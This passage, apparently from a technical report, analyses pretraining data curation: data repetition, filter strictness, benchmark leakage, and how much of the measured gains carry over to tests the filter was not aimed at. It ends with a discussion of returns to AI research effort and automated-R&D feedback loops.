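If this formula held for the filtered corpora, training for 15 trillion tokens on DCLM-Baseline's 1 trillion distinct tokens would be equivalent to training on about 10 trillion fresh tokens. The same run on FineWeb-Edu's 0.2 trillion would be equivalent to about 3 trillion. The second figure is probably too high, because the formula underestimates the harm from very many passes over the data. With 44 passes, for example, the loss began to rise partway through training.

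The worth of a repeat also depends on the size of the model. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models with 1 to 16 passes and compared each with a model of the same size that saw the same number of fresh tokens. Repetition added to the loss, in bits per byte, by

ΔL = 0.0203·z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)·N/U

In this formula, R is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. The penalty rises with each extra pass and falls with more distinct text per parameter. For 15 passes over DCLM-Baseline's distinct text, the formula gives very different results for the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models.

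| Model | Tokens per parameter | z | Predicted added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1,875 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 405 billion parameters | 37 | 5.7 | 0.13 |

The first predicted increase in loss is about the smallest that Chai and Xiong's experiments could detect. The second is large relative to the losses of around 1 bit per byte in the comparisons with The Pile. Both predictions come from a formula fitted to models of at most 361 million parameters, so only the contrast between the two predictions deserves attention. Some direct evidence supports that contrast. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When the distinct text grew in proportion to the model, the best number barely changed.

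They also estimate that repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average after four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300. Muennighoff's figure of four passes is therefore a reasonable rule for models trained near the Chinchilla ratio but too strict for small models trained for much longer.

The limit on repetition also varies with the text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) repeated high-quality text on one subject within a stream of fresh web pages and found that the best number of repeats differed substantially between subjects.

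### Ten passes over good text or one over ordinary text

Muennighoff and colleagues compared repeated text with fresh text of the same quality. A developer who has used up a filtered corpus usually has to choose instead between repeating it and training on fresh text that the filter rejected.

DCLM-Baseline is the best-scoring tenth of a larger corpus made with RefinedWeb's rules. Fang and colleagues trained models of 1 billion to 12.6 billion parameters with either one pass over a sample of the larger corpus or ten passes over a DCLM-Baseline sample a tenth of the size. Ten passes gave the higher CORE score at every training budget, and the lead was wider on MMLU.

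This result depended on a change in weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages a model from memorizing its training text. The next table gives CORE scores for 12.6-billion-parameter models trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, using about 1.9 × 10²² FLOPs each.

| Passes | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
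| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay in proportion to the square root of the number of passes. For ten passes, the rule would slightly more than triple it, although doubling worked better in their own test.

Ten passes lowered the score by 6.1 points with the usual weight decay and by 2.7 with the best setting. DCLM-Baseline gained 10.6 points per tenfold increase in compute in the testbed, so these losses are equivalent to dividing the compute by 3.8 and by 1.8. Its multiplier over RefinedWeb in that testbed was about 3, which ten passes would reduce to below 1 with the usual weight decay and to roughly 1.7 with the best setting. This calculation is rough because the slope comes from smaller models, but it agrees with the finding that the filtered corpus does better only after the weight decay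 is adjusted.

The experiment's ten passes also correspond to fewer than ten passes over the published DCLM-Baseline corpus, which has 3.8 trillion tokens but only 1 trillion distinct ones. The samples were small enough to contain few near-copies, so ten passes over them are closest to training on 10 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Ten passes over the full corpus would repeat the distinct text about 38 times, far outside the tested range.

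In some of the other runs, one pass over the larger, RefinedWeb-style corpus worked better than repeating the strict one, because the distinct text in the strict corpus fell well below the Chinchilla amount for the model. Fang and colleagues expect that a developer with plenty of compute and very little data would do better to repeat the looser corpus a couple of times than to repeat the strict one heavily.

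A smaller experiment is consistent with their main result. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a 350-million-parameter German model did better after 3.6 passes over 28 billion tokens of dense, filtered text than after one pass over 100 billion tokens of more varied text. It was trained on nearly 290 tokens per parameter, which is in the range where Chai and Xiong found that repetition does little harm.

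### Using the whole crawl

Patel and Han suspect that large models need less filtering. They argue that a big model can absorb poor text and still learn from the rest, while strict filtering would force dozens of passes over the remaining text. The most direct evidence for this view comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM's raw pool, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of increasing size for increasing lengths of time on all six datasets.

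| Version of the sample | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition filter | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| All of RefinedWeb's rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% |

With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave a worse loss than all five filtered versions. For models of 330 million parameters or more, it overtook them after enough training, and the best result of all came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on it. The team measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic textbooks and articles. These texts are clean, so the tests probably didn't favor the unfiltered sample.

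They then deliberately added two kinds of junk, strings of invented words and extra web pages with their words in random order. Both harmed a 15-million-parameter model. For a 330-million-parameter model, adding shuffled pages eventually lowered the loss at every dose except the largest. The model given that dose, eight times the size of the original sample, had not caught up when training stopped. A shuffled page still shows which words appear together, and a large enough model can apparently use that information.

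A simple mathematical model in the paper gives a possible reason. It represents pretraining as learning k separate tasks with a linear model whose capacity, or rank, is r. If the inputs of different tasks don't overlap, the lowest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ₖ + noise

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns to be learned, from strongest to weakest. A model with r smaller than k has to leave out the weakest patterns, so junk can displace something useful. Once r reaches k, there is room for everything and the junk does no harm. A Transformer is far more complicated, so this model shows only that such behavior is possible.

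The result doesn't show that filtering is useless at current budgets. A 2.1% share of 670 million tokens is about 14 million, far too few for a model with 1 billion parameters. As the sample grew, the model trained on unfiltered text needed more compute to overtake the one trained on text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules. At 1 billion parameters, it took about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. With the largest sample, an 80-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text never overtook its filtered counterpart.

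Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered text would outperform text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. They got similar answers by assuming 600 tokens per parameter and by assuming four passes over the pool. The first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters that makes some 40 passes, and the second a model with about 170 trillion parameters. They cite an estimate that the largest pretraining runs use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, 1/2,000 of the amount required, and a forecast that such runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030. They expect filtering to stay important wherever compute is the limit.

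### Where the studies disagree

| Study | Largest model | Compute of its largest comparison | Passes | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | Under 1 | CORE |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 9.3 × 10²¹ | Usually 1 to 44 | Loss |
| Fang and colleagues | 12.6 billion | 1.9 × 10²² | 1 to 10 | CORE |
| Chai and Xiong | 2 billion | About 2 × 10²⁰ | 1 to 16 | Loss |
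| Mohri and colleagues | 7 billion | At least 6 × 10²⁰ | 1 to over 100 | Loss |

Fang and Mohri reach opposite conclusions about filtering partly because they held different things fixed. Fang and colleagues fixed the amount of training and asked which text to use, while Mohri and colleagues fixed the pool of pages and increased compute until the models stopped improving or the money ran out. Both can be right, and Fang's expectation about developers with scarce data is consistent with Mohri's result.

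The choice of measure may explain some of the remaining difference. Mohri and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Thiziri Nait Saada and others, in which a quality classifier could improve benchmark scores without improving loss on high-quality text. Loss may therefore understate how much a filter improves benchmark scores.

Patel and Han argue that strict filtering becomes more harmful with longer training, noting that the largest developers train models on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule gives. Fang's results and Chai and Xiong's conflict with this argument, because both indicate that a model with more training tokens per parameter tolerates more passes over the same data. For a given corpus and number of tokens, repetition therefore harms a smaller model less. Patel and Han's concern applies best to a very large model trained near the Chinchilla ratio, but no experiment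 in the table used a model larger than 12.6 billion parameters.

### Nemotron-CC's run of 15 trillion tokens

Su and colleagues built Nemotron-CC for long training runs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in two phases, using about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs, nearly 40 times the compute of Fang's largest runs.

| Phase | Total tokens | From Nemotron-CC | Quality levels used |
|---|---|---|---|
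| 1 | 9 trillion | 5.3 trillion | Medium, medium-high and high |
| 2 | 6 trillion | 1.9 trillion | High only |

Those levels hold about 4.6 trillion tokens, including the rephrased versions of high-quality pages, so the run's 7.2 trillion tokens of web text averaged about 1.6 passes over them. Drawing the same amount from DCLM-Baseline would have taken about seven passes over its distinct text. The high-quality pages appeared more often than average, and rephrased text repeats a page's content in new words. Rephrasing may be better than plain repetition, since replacing four of eight copies with rewritten text gained 0.9 points in the team's runs of 1 trillion tokens.

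The team scored the finished model and Llama 3.1 8B with the same test software.

| Test | Nemotron-CC model | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.3 | 65.3 |
| ARC, harder half | 58.1 | 55.0 |
| ARC, easier half | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| PIQA | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 45.4 | 46.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) | 73.8 | 74.7 |
| Social IQA | 47.4 | 48.3 |
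| RACE (reading comprehension) | 37.8 | 39.1 |
| Average of ten | 64.7 | 64.2 |

The Nemotron-CC model leads on four tests and trails on six. Without MMLU, both averages are 64.1, so MMLU accounts for nearly all of the half-point lead in the average. The paper reports only one run of the model, and a lead that small could be due to chance.

The team's shorter runs allow a rough estimate of how much extra compute would produce the same lead. After 1 trillion tokens, its 8-billion-parameter models had averaged 57.8 on these tests with the full corpus and 60.1 with the high-quality subset. Reaching 64.7 took 15 times the tokens, a gain of 4 to 6 points per tenfold increase, depending on the starting score. At that rate, the half-point lead is equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 times the compute. The same calculation for MMLU alone gives 2.2 to 3.3 times.

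Neither figure measures the gain from the data alone, because Llama 3.1 has a different recipe and a private training mixture, and more than half of the Nemotron-CC model's text came from other sources, such as code, books and papers. The run does show that an open web corpus can supply nearly half of the text for a 15-trillion-token run that produces a model about as good as Meta's. At 1 trillion tokens, the high-quality subset led DCLM-Baseline by 3.1 points on average, but the paper reports no 15-trillion-token run on DCLM-Baseline to show whether that lead lasted.

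## Whether the gains extend beyond the benchmarks

Nearly all of the Nemotron-CC model's lead over Llama 3.1 came from one benchmark, MMLU. A higher MMLU score can have three causes. The new training text may be better in general, which would improve the model at almost everything. It may resemble MMLU in subject or form, which would improve the model at MMLU and similar tests. Or it may contain MMLU questions. The compute multiplier is the same in each case, but only a general improvement would carry over to untested tasks.

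### Leaked test questions

Researchers publish benchmarks on the web, other sites copy them, and the copies end up in Common Crawl. Li and colleagues deleted leaked MMLU questions from DCLM-Baseline and retrained their 6.9-billion-parameter model. They did the same for HellaSwag. For MMLU they searched only for the last sentence of each question, so that they would still find copies with different formatting. This also deleted a good deal of text that did not come from MMLU.

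| Test | Original corpus | Matches removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| HellaSwag | 77.9 | 78.4 |

Neither score fell, but the rise on MMLU is probably due to chance. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Mizrahi and colleagues at Apple trained ten models of about this size on the same corpus, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text. The models' MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

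Li's team also ran the MMLU search on FineWeb-Edu and a later version of Dolma, and found roughly similar amounts of leaked text in all three corpora. Su and colleagues report that models trained on DCLM score higher on MMLU than models trained on FineWeb, although FineWeb contains more leaked MMLU text.

The Nvidia team did not remove test questions from Nemotron-CC. The team's reasons are that researchers have not agreed on a method, that the effect is uncertain, and that DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Llama 3.1's training data also contain leaked questions. The comparisons are therefore roughly even, but how much of Nemotron-CC's score depends on leaks is unknown. The usual check would miss many of them because it looks for matching strings, and the rephrased part of the corpus may word a question differently. For this reason, Mizrahi and colleagues did not remove test questions from Nemotron-CC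 either when they used it in their own experiments.

### Gains that differ by test

Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain DCLM-Baseline's scores, and it is untested as an explanation for Nemotron-CC's. Resemblance between the training text and the benchmarks is harder to rule out. If the text were better in general, scores should rise on most tests, but in the 8-billion-parameter models that Su's team trained on 1 trillion tokens, the lead of Nemotron-CC's high-quality subset over DCLM-Baseline varies widely from test to test.

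| Test | DCLM-Baseline | Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 44.1 | 55.8 | +11.7 |
| ARC, harder half | 47.0 | 52.9 | +5.9 |
| MMLU | 53.4 | 59.0 | +5.6 |
| ARC, easier half | 74.7 | 78.8 | +4.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 45.4 | +1.4 |
| Social IQA | 45.6 | 46.6 | +1.0 |
| PIQA | 79.7 | 80.1 | +0.4 |
| HellaSwag | 76.3 | 76.6 | +0.3 |
| Winogrande | 69.1 | 69.4 | +0.3 |
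| RACE | 36.5 | 36.4 | −0.1 |

About 90% of the total gain comes from four tests, all made up of short multiple-choice questions about facts or common sense. Nearly half of the high-quality subset is question-and-answer text written by a language model, and some of the questions are multiple-choice. One published example is a question about what flossing can prevent, with options A to D.

Rewritten text may raise benchmark scores because it resembles the benchmarks in form, and some evidence supports this. Mizrahi and colleagues trained 6.7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens from different parts of Nemotron-CC. The model trained only on original pages scored 28.8% on MMLU, close to guessing, while the one trained only on rewritten text scored 55.4%. On LAMBADA, the model trained on original pages did better, scoring 67.2% against 62.8%. But most of the rewritten text was made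 from the best pages, so this comparison mixes the effect of rewriting with the effect of selection.

The rewriting experiment by Su and colleagues separates the effect of selecting pages from the effect of rewriting them. Giving a model more high-quality pages, with no rewriting, raised CommonsenseQA from 36.9 to 47.3, while HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande each fell by less than a point. Rewriting half of the copies of those pages then added only 0.6 points on CommonsenseQA. So the uneven pattern appeared before any model wrote questions and answers, and it probably comes from the subject matter that trained filters tend to select.

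### What informed readers call good text

If a filter worked by finding better text, we might expect knowledgeable readers to agree with its choices. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to judge 499 random pages that had already passed the rule-based filters. Three people marked each page as useful or not useful for training, and they agreed with each other 71% of the time on average.

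The team then measured how often each filter ranked a page the readers had accepted above one they had rejected. The filter based on a language model's judgment of whether a page is useful did so about 82% of the time, but models trained on its selection scored only about 28.5 on CORE. Several fastText filters did so only about 73% of the time, yet models trained on their selections scored above 31. On most individual tests, the team found no relation between a filter's agreement with the readers and the model's score. The instructions had encouraged the readers to study the benchmarks first, so unfamiliarity with the benchmarks does not explain the result. Li's team suspects that people choose text with too little variety.

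Filters may do more than find test-like text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that a filter's main value lies in removing bad text at scale, and that small, high-quality collections work better as examples for a filter than as training text because they lack variety. Removing bad text should help on a wide range of tasks. To find out how much of a gain is general, researchers need to design a filter around some tests and score the model on others.

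### Selecting pages by their likeness to a test

Mizrahi's team did this with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. Instead of deciding what good text looks like, they selected web pages that resemble benchmark questions:

1. Take a random sample of 10 million pages, less than 0.1% of the corpus.
2. Use an existing embedding model to turn every page, and every benchmark question with its answer, into a list of numbers.
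3. For each of more than 14,000 benchmark questions, rank all the sampled pages by similarity.
4. Score each page by the best rank that any question gave it.
5. Train a fastText classifier to recognize the top 10% of the sample, run it on the whole corpus, and keep the best-scoring 10% of tokens.

If question i puts page j at rank r_ij, the page's score is

S_j = max over i of v(r_ij)

where v is a function that falls as the rank number rises, such as 1/r. A page that ranks fifth for one chemistry question and millions of places down for everything else scores 1/5, while a page that ranks 1,000th for every question scores only 1/1,000. Rewarding one close match worked much better than rewarding average similarity, 62.2 against 58.2 on the team's ten main tests.

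The selected pages are not copies of the questions. Even the top-ranked pages had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to their nearest question, where 1 means the same direction. The team also used only the benchmarks' training questions where these exist, and deleted overlaps with the test questions from one of its two corpora. These precautions barely changed the result. Selecting pages to match the test questions gave 62.4 instead of 62.3, and skipping the deletion gave 62.5.

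To convert scores into compute, the team trained 53 models on each of 11 datasets. The models had 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and were trained on 1.1 billion to 152 billion tokens. For each dataset and benchmark, the team fitted a Chinchilla-type formula to the models' loss on the benchmark's correct answers. This loss is measured on the same answers whatever the training data, which avoids the problem with ordinary loss. A fitted S-shaped curve then converts the loss into accuracy. For each amount of compute, the team found the best model size and its predicted accuracy, then calculated the ratio of the compute two datasets needed to reach that accuracy. The published multiplier is the average of this ratio over the accuracies that both datasets reach.

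The team drew pages from two sources: DCLM's version of the RefinedWeb corpus, which was filtered by rules but not by a trained model, and the full Nemotron-CC. Aiming BETR at the ten main tests gave a multiplier of 4.7 over the unfiltered source in both cases. The multiplier over DCLM's filter was 1.8 on the first source and 2.5 on the second, which the team summarizes as 2.1. On Nemotron-CC, BETR also gave a multiplier of 2.8 over Nvidia's high-quality selection.

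Each figure averages very different results. The next table gives the multipliers over the unfiltered DCLM source, test by test.

| Test | DCLM's filter | BETR aimed at 39 other tests | BETR aimed at these ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easier half | 10.2 | 13.5 | 17.9 |
| ARC, harder half | 8.7 | 10.2 | 13.8 |
| MMLU | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 3.2 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| LAMBADA | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
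| TriviaQA | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Winogrande | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| WebQuestions | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.7 |
| Ten-test average | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

On school science questions, training on text selected by DCLM's filter matches training on unfiltered text with ten times the compute. On PIQA the filter gives no gain, even with the same pages, models and fitting method. Mizrahi's team suggests that selection helps most when a few pages hold the relevant facts, and least when a skill depends on language in general. Results on PIQA also depend heavily on whether the selection method targets it. BETR matched unfiltered text trained with 9.7 times the compute when PIQA was among its targets, but only half the compute when it was not.

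For these fits the team dropped the lettered options and scored each answer's text, so the MMLU figure is not just the effect of learning to answer with a letter. In the usual lettered format, DCLM's filter led by 25.4 points after 140 billion tokens and 8.5 after 1.4 trillion. The earlier lead is so large because the model trained on unfiltered text was still scoring near chance.

### Tests that the filter was not aimed at

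The BETR multipliers are the cleanest in this literature because BETR used a fixed recipe, trained hundreds of models across a range of compute budgets, and measured the noise between runs. Its tests on 39 benchmarks it did not target also give the clearest reason not to read such a multiplier as general progress. Those tests used 6.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with about 6 × 10²² FLOPs.

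| Selection | DCLM source: ten main tests | DCLM source: 39 other tests | Nemotron-CC: ten main tests | Nemotron-CC: 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| Nvidia's high-quality selection | not applicable | not applicable | 65.7 | 47.7 |
| DCLM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

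On the DCLM source, the selection that did best on the ten main tests did no better than unfiltered text on the other 39. On the subset of those 39 that involves mathematics and symbols, it scored 20.8, against 22.5 for unfiltered text. On Nemotron-CC, it kept a gain of 3.5 points over no selection but still trailed DCLM's filter. A corpus can therefore raise scores on all ten main tests without raising them elsewhere, even though the ten seem to sample ability broadly, covering school science, trivia, common sense and reading.

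DCLM's filter has some advantage on the 39 tests because they come from the DCLM suite, which Li's team used to choose the filter's examples. BETR has a larger one, since the version aimed at the 39 used all their questions, including the ones it was later scored on. BETR's results on the ten main tests are the fair check, and they support some general improvement. Aiming at 39 unrelated benchmarks produced a multiplier of 3.1 on the ten, slightly above DCLM's 2.6. The benefit was flat from one to five target benchmarks and then grew as the team added more. A filter with many targets seems to find text that is useful for quite a wide range of tests, though not all of them, since performance dropped on HellaSwag and PIQA.

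The filters also rank different pages highest. Only 19% of the pages in the top tenth were common to DCLM's filter and both versions of BETR. DCLM's filter and the version aimed at the 39 tests shared 32% of their pages, yet models trained on their selections had almost the same scores. So there may be many equally good ways to select a tenth of the web.

How strictly to filter depends on the compute budget as well as the target. When BETR selected from Nemotron-CC for the ten tests, keeping the top 3% of tokens was best at 10²⁰ FLOPs, the top 10% at about 10²² and the top 30% at 10²³. The fitted rule for the best percentage is 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where C is the budget in FLOPs. On the DCLM source the exponent is only 0.14, and the rule gives 10% at 10²³ FLOPs. This supports Patel and Han's suspicion that larger models need less filtering, but the rules are of little use for prediction because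 they disagree widely when extrapolated. Filtering would stop helping at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs under the Nemotron-CC rule and about 10³⁰ under the DCLM rule.

### The Pile on science, law and code

A compute multiplier should therefore be stated with the benchmarks used to measure it, as well as the compute budget. The finding that DCLM's filter is worth 2.6 times the compute holds for ten benchmarks at the budgets Mizrahi's team ran. The same caution applies to Patel and Han's multiplier of 12.0 for six years of data work, which holds for the ten OLMES benchmarks, and to The Pile's low place in their series.

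None of the fixed-recipe comparisons described so far included a programming or legal-knowledge score for The Pile, so its ranking in those areas has to be inferred. The closest measurement is the RefinedWeb team's loss comparison, in which the model trained on The Pile predicted Pile text much better than the web-only model did. That text includes code, papers and court opinions.

In other experiments, training on more technical text lowered scores on general benchmarks. When Mizrahi's team used BETR to select web pages similar to the GitHub and arXiv portions of The Pile, the models averaged 52.3 and 52.6 on the ten main tests, compared with 56.0 without selection. Li and colleagues added the best-scoring GitHub text to DCLM-Baseline, and CORE fell from 31.7 to 30.0. Adding the best arXiv papers lowered CORE by only 0.2 but the average over all 53 tests by a full point. Even that wider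 average is weak evidence about technical skill, because the models had only 1.4 billion parameters and most of the tests concern language. Li's team attributes its models' weakness in code and mathematics to its focus on language understanding.

On a programming test, The Pile would probably rank above the other early corpora because it includes code from GitHub, while C4's curly-bracket rule removes most code. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that the Gopher rules, which RefinedWeb and FineWeb use, misclassify pages with formulas, chemical symbols or code because they rely on surface features such as punctuation and line length. Ultra-FineWeb starts from FineWeb, so it also lacks the pages wrongly removed there. On such a test, the gain from the six years of data work in Patel and Han's grid might therefore be much smaller than 12.0, or even negative relative to The Pile.

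The Pile is unlikely to beat the filters of 2024 and later on school science, where they do best and DCLM's filter has its largest multipliers. But The Pile's biomedical papers could help on questions about research findings. Its court opinions and patents should also help with legal text, though there is the least evidence for law.

A direct test would need larger models than Patel and Han's. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, training on The Pile would include fewer than half a billion tokens of code, and a model that small would fail most programming problems whichever corpus it was trained on. Measuring the probability the model assigns to a correct program, as Ai2 did for its small models, would show a difference between the corpora at a smaller scale than measuring accuracy would.

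## Research effort spent and the return on it

A developer deciding where to put its next researcher also needs to know how much work went into the twelvefold saving from better data and the 3.7-fold saving from better recipes, even if both figures are right for the benchmarks behind them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how laboratories divide their research spending among people, data and compute as one of the biggest unknowns in the field. Public sources report a few of the inputs, mostly compute, and almost nothing about people.

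### What the returns parameter measures

Software efficiency, A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a corpus that halves the compute doubles A. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples A. If r is 0.5, it raises A by about 41%.

Estimates of r rely on a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

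dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the research effort at a given time. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when more people work at once, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises. If λ is 1 and the starting value of A is small enough to ignore, integrating the equation over time gives A^β = βS, where S is the total effort so far. Doubling S then multiplies A by 2^(1/β), so r = 1/β. In general r = λ/β, and if effort and efficiency both grow at constant rates, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

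The value r = 1 matters because of a feedback loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out what would happen if AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so E would grow in proportion to A. Jones's equation then makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up as A rises if r is above 1, even with no new hardware or people, while each doubling of A takes longer than the last if r is below 1.

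Chan and colleagues use averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give an r of about 1.4, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. With λ = 1 and β = 1.33, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 26% longer than the last.

The proportionality between E and A is doubtful. It holds exactly if A measures how efficiently a finished model runs, but curation mostly reduces the compute needed to train a model, which gives a developer better automated researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable and call this assumption potentially questionable.

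### Existing estimates

Epoch AI's earlier *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* described r as crucial to the pace of AI development. The most cited recent estimates are from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), also published by Epoch AI. They first measured effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modeling. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language modeling the highest. The 90% interval for language modeling is 1.07 to 3.21, and the intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

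Their second method uses OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers since 2022. In natural logarithms, compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. Weighting compute at two thirds, its rough share of research spending, gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Cunningham and colleagues also arrive at about 1, by dividing threefold yearly growth in efficiency by threefold yearly growth in staff and experimental compute.

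Neither calculation covers a loop in which compute stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill adjust for this by giving labor a fixed weight of one third in research effort and compute a weight of two thirds. If only labor grows, r falls to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that if labor and compute are complements, so that one is of little use without the other, the loop stalls for lack of compute. They reach opposite conclusions about whether the two are complements, depending on whether they assume that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

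The output side is just as uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI now guesses that software efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He and his colleagues had earlier estimated threefold, and this change alone would roughly double the ratio of growth rates. A comparison by Forethought would lower the ratio. It sets the 21,400-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues project for 2017 to 2025, a doubling about every 7 months, against the 155-fold gain they would project at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a doubling about every 13 months. About half of the apparent model-side doublings therefore came from larger training runs, and attributing them to researchers makes r about twice as high as it should be.

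Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the loop's current strength. They multiply r by the growth in effective research effort for each extra point on Epoch's capability index, and by the response of that index to efficiency, which they put at about 6.5. The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. With r = 1, a one-point gain in capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They calculate about 9% from the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported, though they consider that speedup an overestimate. At 9%, r would have to be about 1.7 for the loop to sustain itself.

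All of these estimates combine data work with model work. The efficiency figures include gains from better corpora. The paper counts come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature, under the headings "natural language processing" and "deep learning". These headings cover papers on both data selection and architecture.

### Why the savings alone cannot settle the question

The 12.0-fold saving from data is 3.58 doublings, and the 3.7-fold saving from recipes is 1.89. Data and recipes would have the same r if effort on data had doubled 1.9 times as often as effort on recipes. The table shows three invented histories. All three assume that researchers had spent 500 person-years on data and 10,000 on recipes by 2019, and that the total for recipes had reached 40,000 by 2025. Effort on recipes therefore doubled twice, which makes r for recipes 0.95.

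| Invented total for data in 2025 | Doublings of data effort | r for data | Which r is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 person-years | 3 | 1.19 | Data |
| 8,000 | 4 | 0.90 | Nearly equal |
| 32,000 | 6 | 0.60 | Recipes |

The savings are the same in all three rows, so the return on data work looks better or worse only because the effort differs. Effort that starts from a small base doubles easily.

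The two meanings of "return" also give different answers in the middle row. In that row, researchers spent 7,500 person-years on data and 30,000 on recipes between 2019 and 2025. Data produced about 7.6 times as many doublings per person-year, yet its r is slightly lower. The expected gain from the next person-year is r divided by the effort already spent, which is 0.90/8,000 for data and 0.95/40,000 for recipes, a ratio of 4.7 to 1. That ratio is useful to a developer deciding whom to hire, and r is useful for forecasting whether progress will speed up once effort grows a thousandfold.

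The gains from data and from recipes overlap, which adds to the uncertainty. Crediting all of the overlap to recipes would reduce data's share to a fourfold saving, or 2.0 doublings. Returns would then be equal only if effort on data and effort on recipes had doubled about the same number of times.

Spending figures would help show how much data work contributes to research. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. Even if the laboratory's choices are imperfect, the share reflects what its managers believe the input is worth. If a laboratory spent 40% of its research budget on data, we could therefore infer that its managers valued data work highly.

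### What the record contains

Compute for experiments is the best-documented input. The DCLM team ran 416 experiments and listed the H100 hours per run for each size, but that list doesn't include the number of runs at each size. The total would be about 11,000 hours if every run had used the 412-million-parameter model at 26 hours each, about 100,000 if every run had used the 1.4-billion-parameter model at 240 hours each, and about 1.5 million if every run had taken 3,700 hours. The single run of 2.6 trillion tokens would take about 70,000 hours at the speed of the 3,700-hour runs.

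The 6ND formula gives 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for a 28-billion-token FineWeb run and 3.6 × 10²¹ for a 350-billion-token run. The testbed's 1.4-billion-parameter runs performed about 10¹⁸ FLOPs per H100 hour, and at that speed the FineWeb runs would take roughly 290 and 3,600 hours. Seventy runs would take about 20,000 hours at the shorter length and 250,000 at the longer. So the two projects' compute probably differed by no more than a factor of ten or so, and both probably used most of it to choose between versions of the text.

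Applying a filter takes much less compute than finding one. Grading all of FineWeb for educational value took 6,000 H100 hours, less than two 7B-1x training runs take in the DCLM testbed. Ultra-FineWeb's classifier needed no GPUs.

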